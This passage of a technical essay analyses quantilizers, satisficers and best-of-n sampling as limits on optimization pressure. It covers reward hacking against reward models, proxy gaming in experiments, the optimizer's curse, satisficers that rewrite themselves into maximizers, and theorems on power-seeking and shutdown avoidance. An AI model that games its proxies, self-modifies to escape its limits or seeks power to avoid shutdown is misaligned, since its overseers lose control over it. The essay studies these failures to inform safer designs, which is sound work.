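A quantilizer facing a long task can treat a whole policy as one action. It samples complete policies, predicts the total score of each and picks one from the top fraction q. The cap then applies to the entire task, but good policies may be extremely rare. If people get each of 20 steps right half the time, only about one attempt in a million gets them all right. The agent would need around a million samples to find one, and setting q to one in a million makes the cap so loose that it gives almost no protection.

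Quantilizing each step separately takes far fewer samples, but the caps on probability increases multiply across steps. With q = 0.01 at each of two steps, a pair of actions can be 10,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. To keep the overall cap at 100 over 20 steps, the agent would need q = 0.79 at every step, so it could rule out only the worst fifth of actions at each step.

The two methods also select from different sets of options. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 1/8, a quantilizer that chooses whole pairs samples from all pairs whose sum is at least 1.5. One that quantilizes each number separately samples only from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. If all the hidden cost comes from this smaller set, the expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution when each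 number is quantilized separately, and 8 times when whole pairs are.

The multiplication is not a problem if each step causes its own separate harm. The expected harm at each step is then at most 1/q times the base distribution's, and so is the total. But some harms depend on the combination of steps. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share each minute, and the base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. A trader that spells out a dangerous program turns an event with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ into a certainty. Yet it only doubles the probability of each action it takes, so a designer who adds up the harm step by step would think it at most twice as harmful as flipping coins.

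Vanessa Kosoy developed a form of quantilization for finite Markov decision processes. It assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of unknown penalties, one for each state the agent passes through. The designer supplies an ordinary policy σ as the reference and a number η, the largest average penalty that σ is supposed to incur. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes

expected reward − η × maxₛ [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)]

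Here Z(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The ratio is largest in the state where the new policy spends the most time relative to the ordinary policy, and in the worst case all the hidden penalty is in that state. If the ordinary policy spends a thousandth of its time there and the new policy spends a tenth, the ratio is 100 and the new policy loses 100η. If the new policy enters a state that the ordinary policy never enters, the ratio is infinite, so the agent avoids such states.

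Efficient algorithms can compute such a policy approximately and, as Kosoy (2018) showed in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, exactly. Quantilized planning is therefore about as tractable as ordinary planning. But the algorithm uses linear programming to search over all policies for the one with the highest guaranteed value, so the agent again contains an internal maximizer and carries out the plan it finds. The agent's protection comes from the penalty term. The assumption about hidden costs also rules out the trading example, because that harm depends on the whole sequence of trades. A designer could include the full sequence in the state, but the number of states would then double every minute.

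### Early experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy score was deliberately wrong. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley quickly but was scored on how far right it was. In the second, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling but was scored on how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball game in which the score counted points but did not penalize trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer wanted to forbid. People supplied 901 recorded episodes of the first task, 3,835 of the second and 380 of the third.

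Carey built each quantilizer by training a network to imitate only the episodes with proxy scores in the top fraction q. Russo analysed the same method, imitating successes, if those episodes count as the successes. Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

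The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every task, but they beat plain imitation of all the episodes only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a useful guarantee, since the hidden effect there could only lower the score. But the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and these networks learned from small samples, such as the about four episodes that make up the top 1% of 380 in pinball.

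*Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than something practical to build. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote that how to train one at all is an open problem. But a designer can approximate a quantilizer with a language model without any training, because the model is already a distribution that anyone can sample from.

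### Choosing the best of n responses

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the response with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so the probability of returning it is at most n times the probability that the language model writes it in a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a 0.01-quantilizer.

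Best-of-n and quantilization differ within that cap. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe best-of-n in terms of u, a response's rank by reward score on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response of rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 100, the factor is 100 at the top and 37 at the 99th percentile, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer applies a factor of 100 throughout the top 1% and zero below.

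A standard measure of how far a method moves from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that the method returns. For best-of-n, it follows from the formula that the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Method | Largest factor | Average rank by reward score | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 50% | 0 |
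| Best of 100 | 100 | 99.0% | 5.2 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 99.5% | 6.6 |
| Best of 512 | 512 | 99.8% | 7.6 |

So best-of-100 is a slightly milder form of selection than the quantilizer. However, n usually grows with the available compute. If a designer makes 1,000 draws and takes the best one, the cap rises to 1,000. Picking at random from the best ten would keep the cap at 100, and the extra draws would only make the estimate of the cut-off more accurate.

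Khalaf and colleagues proved that as n grows, the true quality of the chosen responses either rises throughout, falls throughout, falls and then rises, or rises and then falls. The last pattern is called reward hacking, because past the turning point, increasing n raises the reward model's scores but makes the responses worse.

In one of their experiments, they made the reward score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring 5% of responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. The highest-scoring of 50 draws comes from that flawed 5% about 92% of the time. From around n = 50, choosing randomly among the n responses, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score, did about 10% better than taking the highest-scoring one. A 0.01-quantilizer would have done badly, since the whole top 1% it samples from lies in the flawed region. A 0.2-quantilizer would pick from that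 region a quarter of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the best n, or the best degree of softness, but the designer must know the true quality of some responses to use it. A modest sample can be enough to locate the turning point, because there is at most one.

The decline can be severe. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and measured how often the chosen answer was correct. They also tried a typicality check, in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. It predicts poorly on unusual ones, so a large prediction error suggests that an answer's reward score may be unreliable. One of their selection rules subtracts this error from the reward score, and another picks the answer with the smallest error regardless of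 its reward score.

| Test | Reward score, at its best n | Reward score, n = 512 | Score minus error, n = 512 | Smallest error only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues trained the check only on GSM8K. On the two other tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. All these rules still pick the highest-scoring answer in the sample, so they maximize over 512 options. The protection in the last two columns comes from a better score.

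The cap does not prevent this decline because it only limits harms that are rare in the base distribution, such as one that occurs in a millionth of ordinary responses. A small model's answers are often wrong to begin with. If the error rate is 20%, a cap of 512 times that rate is above 100% and has no effect.

### Stopping at a threshold

A system can also draw responses one at a time and return the first that scores at least t. This is a satisficer in Simon's sense and also a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the base distribution that scores at least t. The designer chooses t, but q then depends on the prompt. If half of all responses reach t, the system barely departs from the base model, but if only one in a million does, it applies about 20 bits of selection.

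A limit on the number of draws prevents this. If the system gives up after 100 draws, no response can be more than 100 times as likely as under the base model. Failure after 100 draws suggests that the base model rarely produces acceptable responses, but it can't show that the target is infeasible.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to safety, an idea it takes from Simon and from Chehade and colleagues (2025). Its method, SafeThink, protects models that reason step by step about images and text against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A reward model scores each reasoning step for safety. SafeThink keeps the step if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise discards it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and lets the model try again.

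Above the threshold, the share of responses that GPT-4 judged safe levelled off at about 90%. Raising the safety score further therefore gained little, and doing so tends to make a model less useful on harmless requests. But GPT-4 still judged about one accepted response in ten unsafe, and a higher threshold on the same score would not have removed most of them.

Sampling alone failed in these experiments. Ghosal and colleagues drew up to 20 candidates for the next step from the unassisted model and kept the safest, but the score stayed below the threshold. If only one candidate in 1,000 is safe, 20 draws will include a safe one about 2% of the time. Once they inserted the three-word phrase into the prompt, two draws were enough. An agent that judged feasibility from its own 20 samples would have wrongly concluded that the target was infeasible.

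Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough. On one set of jailbreaks, the share of successful attacks on the model R1-Onevision fell from 69% to under 6%. Accuracy on a test of mathematical reasoning barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%.

SafeThink doesn't search for the safest response while it runs, but its designers ran an optimizer once beforehand, over a short list of phrases that people could read. They had GPT-4 write the phrases, measured on 500 held-out examples how often each one led to a safe step and how far it shifted the model's behaviour, and kept the one that did best.

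## How an internal maximizer changes what the agent does

An agent with a modest target may still contain a subroutine that computes the achievable maximum. That subroutine can push the agent toward extreme behavior in several ways, some of which apply even if the agent never carries out the maximizing plan.

### From the maximum to the action

An internal maximizer affects the agent's behavior most directly by setting its target. The house seller can easily reach 90% of the best achievable average, but a 99% target is $16,500. The next-best policy averages only $16,333, so the seller has to follow the best one at least half the time. A target stated in dollars avoids this because it doesn't depend on what the maximizer computes.

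A planner can also use the maximum to adjust its target along the way. Clipping did this in the apple example, and when the target fell at the end of an action's interval, the robot had to maximize or minimize from then on. Rescaling also adjusts the target, but it can skew the result when the computed maximum is wrong. The agent that wanted 50 apples on average aimed for 10 at the grocer, who sold up to 100, and for 90 at the wholesaler, who sold up to 900. Suppose its model puts the wholesaler's limit at 9,900. The range of possible averages before the coin flip then runs from 0 to 5,000, so 50 is only 1% of the way up. The agent therefore aims for 1 apple at the grocer and 99 at the wholesaler, where its model overestimates most. If it used moderate reference policies, its targets would not depend on the wholesaler's limit.

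The agent may also reuse the maximizing plan. The acceptance prices behind the $16,667 also meet every lower target, so they are a valid witness for a target of $15,000, and the agent usually has them in memory already. A programmer who needs some policy that meets the target may just return them. As *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* points out, maximizing would still satisfy an agent that wants "at least" a certain total. Adding an upper limit to the target doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could mix the maximizing plan with a minimizing one to get a result in between. The designer has to exclude the maximizing plan from the candidates and find a witness some other way.

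Finally, a search over a learned model tends to find the inputs where the model is most wrong. Suppose the seller learns from sales records in which nobody refused an offer on the last day, and the model wrongly predicts that refusing would bring $30,000, when the house would actually stay unsold. The backward calculation compares every option on every day, so it always reaches this prediction and returns a policy of refusing every offer. An agent that only evaluates the policy of taking the first offer never uses the faulty prediction. To reduce this risk, a designer can limit the search to plans like those in the records, or test the plan it returns on separate evidence.

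### Keeping the number and discarding the plan

If the subroutine passes on only the maximum and deletes the plan, the agent can't reuse the plan as a witness. The other effects remain. The seller with a 99% target still has to find the best policy, and a planner that rescales its targets still uses the computed range.

The maximum of $30,000 also reflects the error in the learned model, and a 90% target based on it is $27,000. Under the model, accepting even one kind of offer on one day lowers the average to $26,000 or less, so refusing everything is the only fixed rule that seems to reach the target. The agent's own search therefore finds the same plan that the subroutine deleted.

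Deleting the plan is also not enough if the agent keeps a table of Q* for every state and action, because it can recover the plan by picking the action with the highest entry in each state. The agent can also recover it from a table of V* if it has a world model and can look one step ahead. To discard the plan, the subroutine must pass on only a single number for the starting state. The SatisfIA planner can't do this with its default reference policies, because it needs the extremes at every later state to rescale its targets.

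### The optimizer's curse

Search favors overestimated options even when a model has no single glaring fault. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so the top estimate tends to be too high.

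In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate gets, on average, 0.85 less than it expected. With 30 options, the average shortfall would be about 2.

The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best of the three options 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper had understated the curse because of a simulation error, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

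In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the agent moves each estimate toward the typical value for such options before comparing them. If true values and errors vary by the same amount, it should move each estimate halfway, so an estimate of 14 among plans that average 10 becomes 12. The correction works only if the agent has a good idea of how much the options typically differ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar analysis in 2007, describes both papers as hierarchical Bayesian.

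For a maximizer, the curse means that the chosen plan does worse than expected. A satisficer with a relative target has an additional problem, because it judges every other plan against the inflated estimate.

### Maximization bias in Q-learning

Q-learning has the same problem in every update because it moves its estimates toward the highest of several uncertain values. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) describes this as estimating the expected maximum value instead of the maximum expected value.

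Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that this doesn't depend on the source of the errors. Suppose m actions are all truly worth V, and the estimates average V but have a mean squared error of C. Then

highest estimate ≥ V + √(C / (m − 1))

With ten actions and C = 1, the highest estimate is at least ⅓ too high, even if the errors are not independent. It is exactly ⅓ too high when nine estimates are ⅓ too high and the tenth is 3 too low. Typical errors produce a larger bias, which usually grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average bias is (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m actions, or 0.82 for ten.

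Each update passes the bias on to the preceding state. If each of ten steps adds a new error of this kind, the estimate at the start will be about 8.2 too high. The bias need not hurt a maximizer if all values rise equally, but it can hurt an agent that derives a target from the maximum. Suppose the best plan is worth 20 and every estimate is 8 too high. A target of 80% of the maximum is then 22.4 instead of 16, and an agent that judges plans by their actual scores will reject every plan it tries.

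The bias also appears without random noise. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues took ten equally good actions and, for each action, fitted a curve to its exact values at a sample of states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every sample but had larger errors between samples, and the bias was larger. This is a small version of the faulty house-sale model, and it suggests that a more expressive model doesn't automatically solve the problem.

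The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen, consistently overestimated the value of its own policy, sometimes vastly, even though the games were deterministic. In two games with extreme overestimation, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by learning two sets of values. The agent uses one to pick the best action and the other to estimate what that action is worth. If an error in the first set makes an action look best, the second set is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version for neural networks uses an older copy of the same network as the second set, so the two are not fully independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two separate value functions that help train each other. Across 57 Atari games, it overestimated less and performed better overall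 than van Hasselt's version.

### A thousand equally good plans

The earlier example of optimization pressure, with its thousand equally good plans, also shows how much a threshold matters. Suppose each plan is truly worth 10, and the agent's estimates again have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 13.24. A target of 90% of that is 11.9, which is more than any plan is truly worth.

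The table compares five ways of choosing a plan. If several plans qualify, the agent picks one at random. In the last column, the only change is that one plan's estimate is 100 too high, perhaps because the plan tampers with the counter.

| Rule | Plans that qualify | Average error of the chosen plan | Average error with one flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Estimate above a fixed target of 9 | about 841 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
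| Estimate above 90% of the highest estimate | about 28 | 2.3 | 100 |
| Estimate in the top 1% | 10 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Highest estimate | 1 | 3.24 | 100 |

The agents in the second and third rows are both satisficers that pick at random among acceptable plans. One applies almost no optimization pressure, while the other comes much closer to the maximizer because its threshold is more selective. If the second satisficer had been given the true maximum of 10, a 90% target would have been 9 and the two agents would have behaved identically. The internal maximizer changed the agent's behaviour only by setting the threshold, without supplying a plan.

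More search makes this worse. With a million plans, the highest estimate is about 14.86, so the 90% target is 13.4. The average error of the chosen plan rises to 3.6, more than the maximizer's error with a thousand plans. The average error for the agent with a fixed target of 9 stays at 0.29.

The flawed plan raises the 90% target to 99, so only that plan qualifies. An agent with the fixed target picks it about one time in 840. An agent using the top-1% rule picks it one time in ten, which is in line with the quantilizer's cap.

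In this example, picking an overestimated plan does no harm, because every plan is worth 10. The error measures only how strongly the agent selects for overestimates. Whether that selection does harm depends on how the errors relate to the plans' true worth.

### Correlated and heavy-tailed errors

Errors that all plans share reduce the pressure, because overestimating every plan by the same amount gives none of them an advantage. Suppose each error still has a standard deviation of 1, but three-quarters of its variance is common to all thousand plans. The part that differs between plans then has a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate averages 11.6, and the agent with the 90% target picks plans whose average error is about 0.7 instead of 2.3.

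A correlation between a plan's error and its true worth can help or hurt. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where both are normal and average zero. If an agent accepts only plans whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average true worth of the accepted plans is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of true worth, b is the variance of the errors, and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the threshold raises true worth by 0.8 points. With c = 1 it raises true worth by 0.71 points, because good plans tend to be overestimated and part of a high score is error. With c = −1 it raises true worth by a full point.

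Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true worth varies more than the errors do, which keeps the result positive. If the errors vary more, the result can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, raising the threshold by one point lowers true worth by a quarter of a point, so a relative target would do harm just by being selective.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied an agent that picks at random among plans that score above a threshold, which they note could model a satisficer. The result depends on the errors in the scores. Errors are heavy-tailed if their extreme values become rare more slowly than an exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of true worth, and have much heavier tails than true worth does, the average true worth of the accepted plans falls back to the average of all plans as the threshold rises. A very high score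 then almost always comes from one huge error, so a highly selective agent does no better than one that chooses at random. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, as normal errors do, and there is no limit on how good plans can be, the average true worth keeps rising with the threshold.

That reassuring result depends on the agent's errors being independent of the plans' true value. In a counterexample based on one from Kwa and colleagues, the agent estimates exceptionally good and bad plans exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors about middling ones. At a high threshold, almost every accepted plan is a middling one with an inflated estimate, because truly excellent plans are much rarer.

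Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and large errors occur mostly in plans of little worth. As the threshold rises, the average true worth of the accepted plans falls toward zero, the lowest value possible in their example. For one choice of parameters, doubling a high threshold divides the average by four.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models. The scores looked light-tailed in samples of 16,000 and 30,000 texts, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. But in earlier experiments, other researchers had found that quality fell as optimization increased. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality are not independent. Measuring the tail of the scores is therefore not enough for a designer, because the texts with the largest errors may also be the worst ones.

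### Is an exact calculation harmless?

A defender of the SatisfIA planner could reply that none of this applies to it, because it calculates the maximum from a world model instead of estimating it from noisy samples. If the model is correct, the thousand plans all score exactly 10, a 90% target is 9, and every plan qualifies. The maximum is then simple arithmetic, like the $16,667 in the house sale.

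The reply is right about estimation error, but a correct world model doesn't make the score a correct measure of what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume an agent that knows its environment exactly and maximizes a fixed, imperfect objective defined on outcomes. They give conditions under which this leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. Their theorem is about an agent that carries out the best plan, so it doesn't show that an agent that only computes the best plan's score is dangerous. But if that score is used to set the agent's target, a demanding target can rule out every plan except those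 that exploit the objective.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway example. An agent controls two switches at a junction. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash a 1. It can calculate its maximum without error, but if its target is 95% of that maximum, only the crash qualifies. With a fixed target of 0.6, three outcomes qualify, and an agent that picks among them at random causes a crash a third of the time. The lower target makes a crash less likely here, but a modest target protects people well only when few of the outcomes that meet it are bad.

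The reply's other weakness is that a capable, general agent will have learned its model, so the model is unlikely to be exactly correct. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, list three errors that remain in practice in any trained system. A network of finite size can't represent every function, a finite dataset doesn't match the world exactly, and training stops before it finds the best possible network. They add that nobody can determine the tail of the overall error in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of what people want. Nobody can therefore say beforehand how much optimization is too much.

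That conclusion is too strong for some narrow tasks. When people can check the true quality of a sample of results, they can find the turning point by experiment, as Khalaf and colleagues did for best-of-n sampling. But a sample won't reveal a disaster that occurs in one plan in a million, and a search through a million plans may well find it. Exact planning is a good defence for a stock-control program with a small model that people can inspect, but it offers little reassurance about an agent that plans with a learned model of the world.

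### Comparing the remedies

The table uses the thousand-plan example to roughly compare remedies. Each row shows the average error of the chosen plan when the agent picks at random among the qualifying plans.

| How the agent sets its threshold | 1,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the highest estimate | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| The same, after moving every estimate halfway toward 10 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
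| 90% of the highest estimate minus 3 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| 90% of a second, independent estimate of the top plan | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% of the estimate for a reference plan chosen in advance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A fixed target of 9 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The fixed target performs best, but only because 9 is feasible. An unreachable fixed target selects for errors just as an inflated maximum does, so the designer still needs some evidence of what is achievable.

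Cautious estimates can supply that evidence if they subtract more as the number of plans grows, because the bias grows with it. Subtracting 3 works well for a thousand plans but not for a million. A second estimate of the winning plan, as in double Q-learning, avoids this problem if its errors are independent of the first estimate's. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then finds the highest of these. This would lower the estimated maximum from 13.24 to about 12 with two independent estimates per plan, and to about 11 with four.

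Cautious estimates can also turn a satisficer into a maximizer. According to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), the original double Q-learning method tends to underestimate the maximum slightly, so a feasible target near the top of the range may look infeasible. If the agent then lowers the target to the highest value it thinks it can reach, it becomes a maximizer, as the Q-learning agent with pessimistic values did. A designer who uses cautious estimates should therefore have the agent fall back on a known moderate plan, or ask for a new target, when its target seems out of reach.

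An agent that uses moderate reference policies doesn't have to search for a maximum. If a policy is chosen in advance, selection doesn't inflate the estimate of its value, and repeated trials can make the estimate more accurate. The agent can do this without a world model. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference values with expected SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but moves its estimates toward the average value of the actions a policy would take, rather than the value of the best action. Their preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest that this works. The designer still has to choose the policies before looking at the estimates, because picking the most promising of a thousand candidates would reintroduce the optimizer's curse.

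Moderate reference policies suit only moderate targets, so a designer with a higher target has to search for a better policy. The designer can test that policy on fresh data before relying on it, which gives an estimate of its performance free of the errors that led the search to select it.

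## Choosing among options that are all good enough

An agent with a modest, feasible target usually has many ways to reach it. A robot that should bring home 2.5 apples on average can mix walking with staying home, take the bus, or strip a neighbour's orchard one time in 120. Knowing that the target is feasible isn't enough to determine which of these the robot should choose, and some rules for choosing reintroduce a maximizer.

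### Becoming a maximizer in order to satisfice

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* is about agents that can rewrite themselves. A maximizer always takes the option with the higher expected score, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong argues that the expected score is therefore at least as high with a maximizer as with a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximizers. Suppose a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target. Turning itself into a maximizer also reaches the target, because the maximizer can carry out that plan or a better one. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier way to satisfice.

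This move also lets the agent act without first working out whether the target is feasible. It needs neither an example of a policy that reaches the target nor an upper bound on what policies can achieve, since a competent maximizer will reach the target if any policy can.

A satisficer that can't change its own code could build a maximizer instead. One reader of the essay warned that this maximizer might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had what it wanted. Another pointed out that a self-copying paperclip factory would be very dangerous without resembling a maximizer.

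Other readers asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its target would become a maximizer. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer meets the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. This shows that the agent's rule permits the change, which is a weaker claim than the one in the essay's title.

A further objection was that an agent that falls short can simply make the decisions a maximizer would make, without rewriting anything. In reply, a reader invented a game show. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected numbers before the toss are:

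as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

as a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second reaches her target, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

Sally runs into trouble because she applies the same threshold after the toss, even though a win has to make up for a possible loss. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance can commit to refusing the nine without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would behave like a maximizer anyway. In this example it must, because its target of nine is also the most it can expect before the toss. With a target of 8.6, it would only need to refuse the nine one time in five. The SatisfIA planner would do this, because it would raise its target to 9.2 after a win. Another reader noted that an agent that chooses whole policies can still use its original tie-breaking rule when several policies reach the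 target.

One reader doubted that the argument works for an agent with several targets, since maximizing one quantity could ruin another. Armstrong replied that two targets can be combined into one by requiring that the margin of whichever quantity does worse relative to its target be positive on average. This is stricter than requiring each quantity to exceed its own target on average. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two quantities ends up 2 above its target, while the other ends up 1 below. Both averages are above target, but the worse quantity is always 1 below, so the combined target is missed. The reader also argued that the more things an agent must keep at acceptable levels, the harder it becomes to do so while wrecking something people forgot to list.

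### Until someone fixes a tie-break

Armstrong later came to think that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent needs an expected score of 0.5 and can press a button that makes one paperclip. Pressing the button is enough to meet the target. But the agent would also meet it by turning itself into a maximizer of some unrelated quantity, as long as that maximizer would press the button too, or by covering the planet in cheese before pressing the button. The target provides no basis for choosing between these options. A designer who wants the agent to do the minimum has to define "minimum" and build that definition into the agent.

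Armstrong (2015) tried to do so with maximizers. In the scheme proposed in *Creating a satisficer*, agents that maximize other goals, with a very small weight on the satisficer's goal, decide whether to accept the satisficer. A commenter worked out that the maximizer on the other side of the scheme would push the satisficer's score toward its maximum while barely affecting those other goals. The scheme therefore limits side effects more than the score.

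A simpler change is to add an upper limit. The 2017 post *not all non maximisers become maximisers* defines a doubly bounded satisficer, which tries to keep its expected score between two bounds. It generally won't become a maximizer of that score, because the expected score might then exceed the upper bound. It might still become a maximizer of something else, such as a function that equals one when the score is within the bounds and zero otherwise.

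An example in *Agents that don’t become maximisers* shows that such an agent may even need a rule that no maximizer could follow. Three options score 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an average strictly between 4 and 6. One option will be removed at random, and the agent decides beforehand which of the remaining two to take in each case. Only two of the eight fixed rules give an average in that range. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the other reverses all three choices. Both average 5. A maximizer must rank the options consistently, and every consistent ranking gives an average of at most 3.33 or at least 6.67.

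If the agent can wait to see which option disappears, it can take the 5 when it is still available and otherwise flip a coin between 0 and 10. The coin flip has an expected score of 5, so an upper limit on the expected score still lets the agent mix extremes. The agent may also have a reason not to find out how an earlier action scored. If its expected score is 5 only because it doesn't know whether that action scored 0 or 10, finding out would move the expectation outside the bounds.

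### Random choice and power

Dima and colleagues suggest that picking at random among acceptable options can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli reached a less reassuring result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. By seeking power, they mean moving to states from which an agent could do well at many different goals, for instance by staying alive.

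In one example, the game character Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple. A goal gives these outcomes scores of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals. The satisficer has a target score of 3 and picks at random among the outcomes that reach it.

| Score for dying | Number of goals | Maximizer's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
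| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive, and for two of the six goals it certainly survives. Averaged over all six, it survives as often as the maximizer. That average depends only on the options, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive and neither agent's choice rule depends on how the outcomes are labelled.

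The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, where B contains n copies of A. A copy is the set you get by swapping the labels of some outcomes. For any goal, among all the ways of reassigning its scores to the outcomes, at least n times as many make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to 500 others, n is 500. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, agents that take the best of k random options, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. They extend it to every rule that depends only on the expected scores of the options.

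The two views of random choice differ because Dima and colleagues mean random actions, while the satisficer in the theorem picks a random outcome and then brings it about. If Pac-Man moves at random, a ghost soon eats him, but if he picks a random final state of the game and steers toward it, he has to stay alive, because most final states come late in the game. A satisficer that chooses among complete plans is more like the second Pac-Man, and if it is a capable planner, it can carry out the plan it chooses.

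Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes an earlier theorem of this kind about optimal agents. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can't leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this trick solves the problem, or a sensible agent will treat all the sheep-counting states alike, in which case we learn little about shutdown by counting states either. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own goal, not on shuffled versions of it. This is a serious objection to using the theorem to predict what a particular agent will do. It has less force against a designer who uses the theorem as a warning that a satisficing threshold doesn't, by itself, remove the tendency.

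Heitzig replied to Turner that the SatisfIA planner shouldn't choose at random, because harmful ways of reaching a target may be too common for random choice to avoid. Instead, it should select a plan using explicit safety criteria. He also suspected that the theorem tacitly assumes uniform random choice, but it extends to all score-based rules. A safety criterion takes the planner outside the theorem because it depends on something other than the score, such as how unusual an action is. A designer has to supply that criterion deliberately. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) acknowledges that an agent might have an aversion to seeking power that outweighs its usefulness, but says it is natural to suppose that, by default, an attraction to power is equally likely.

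### Maximizers inside the safety criteria

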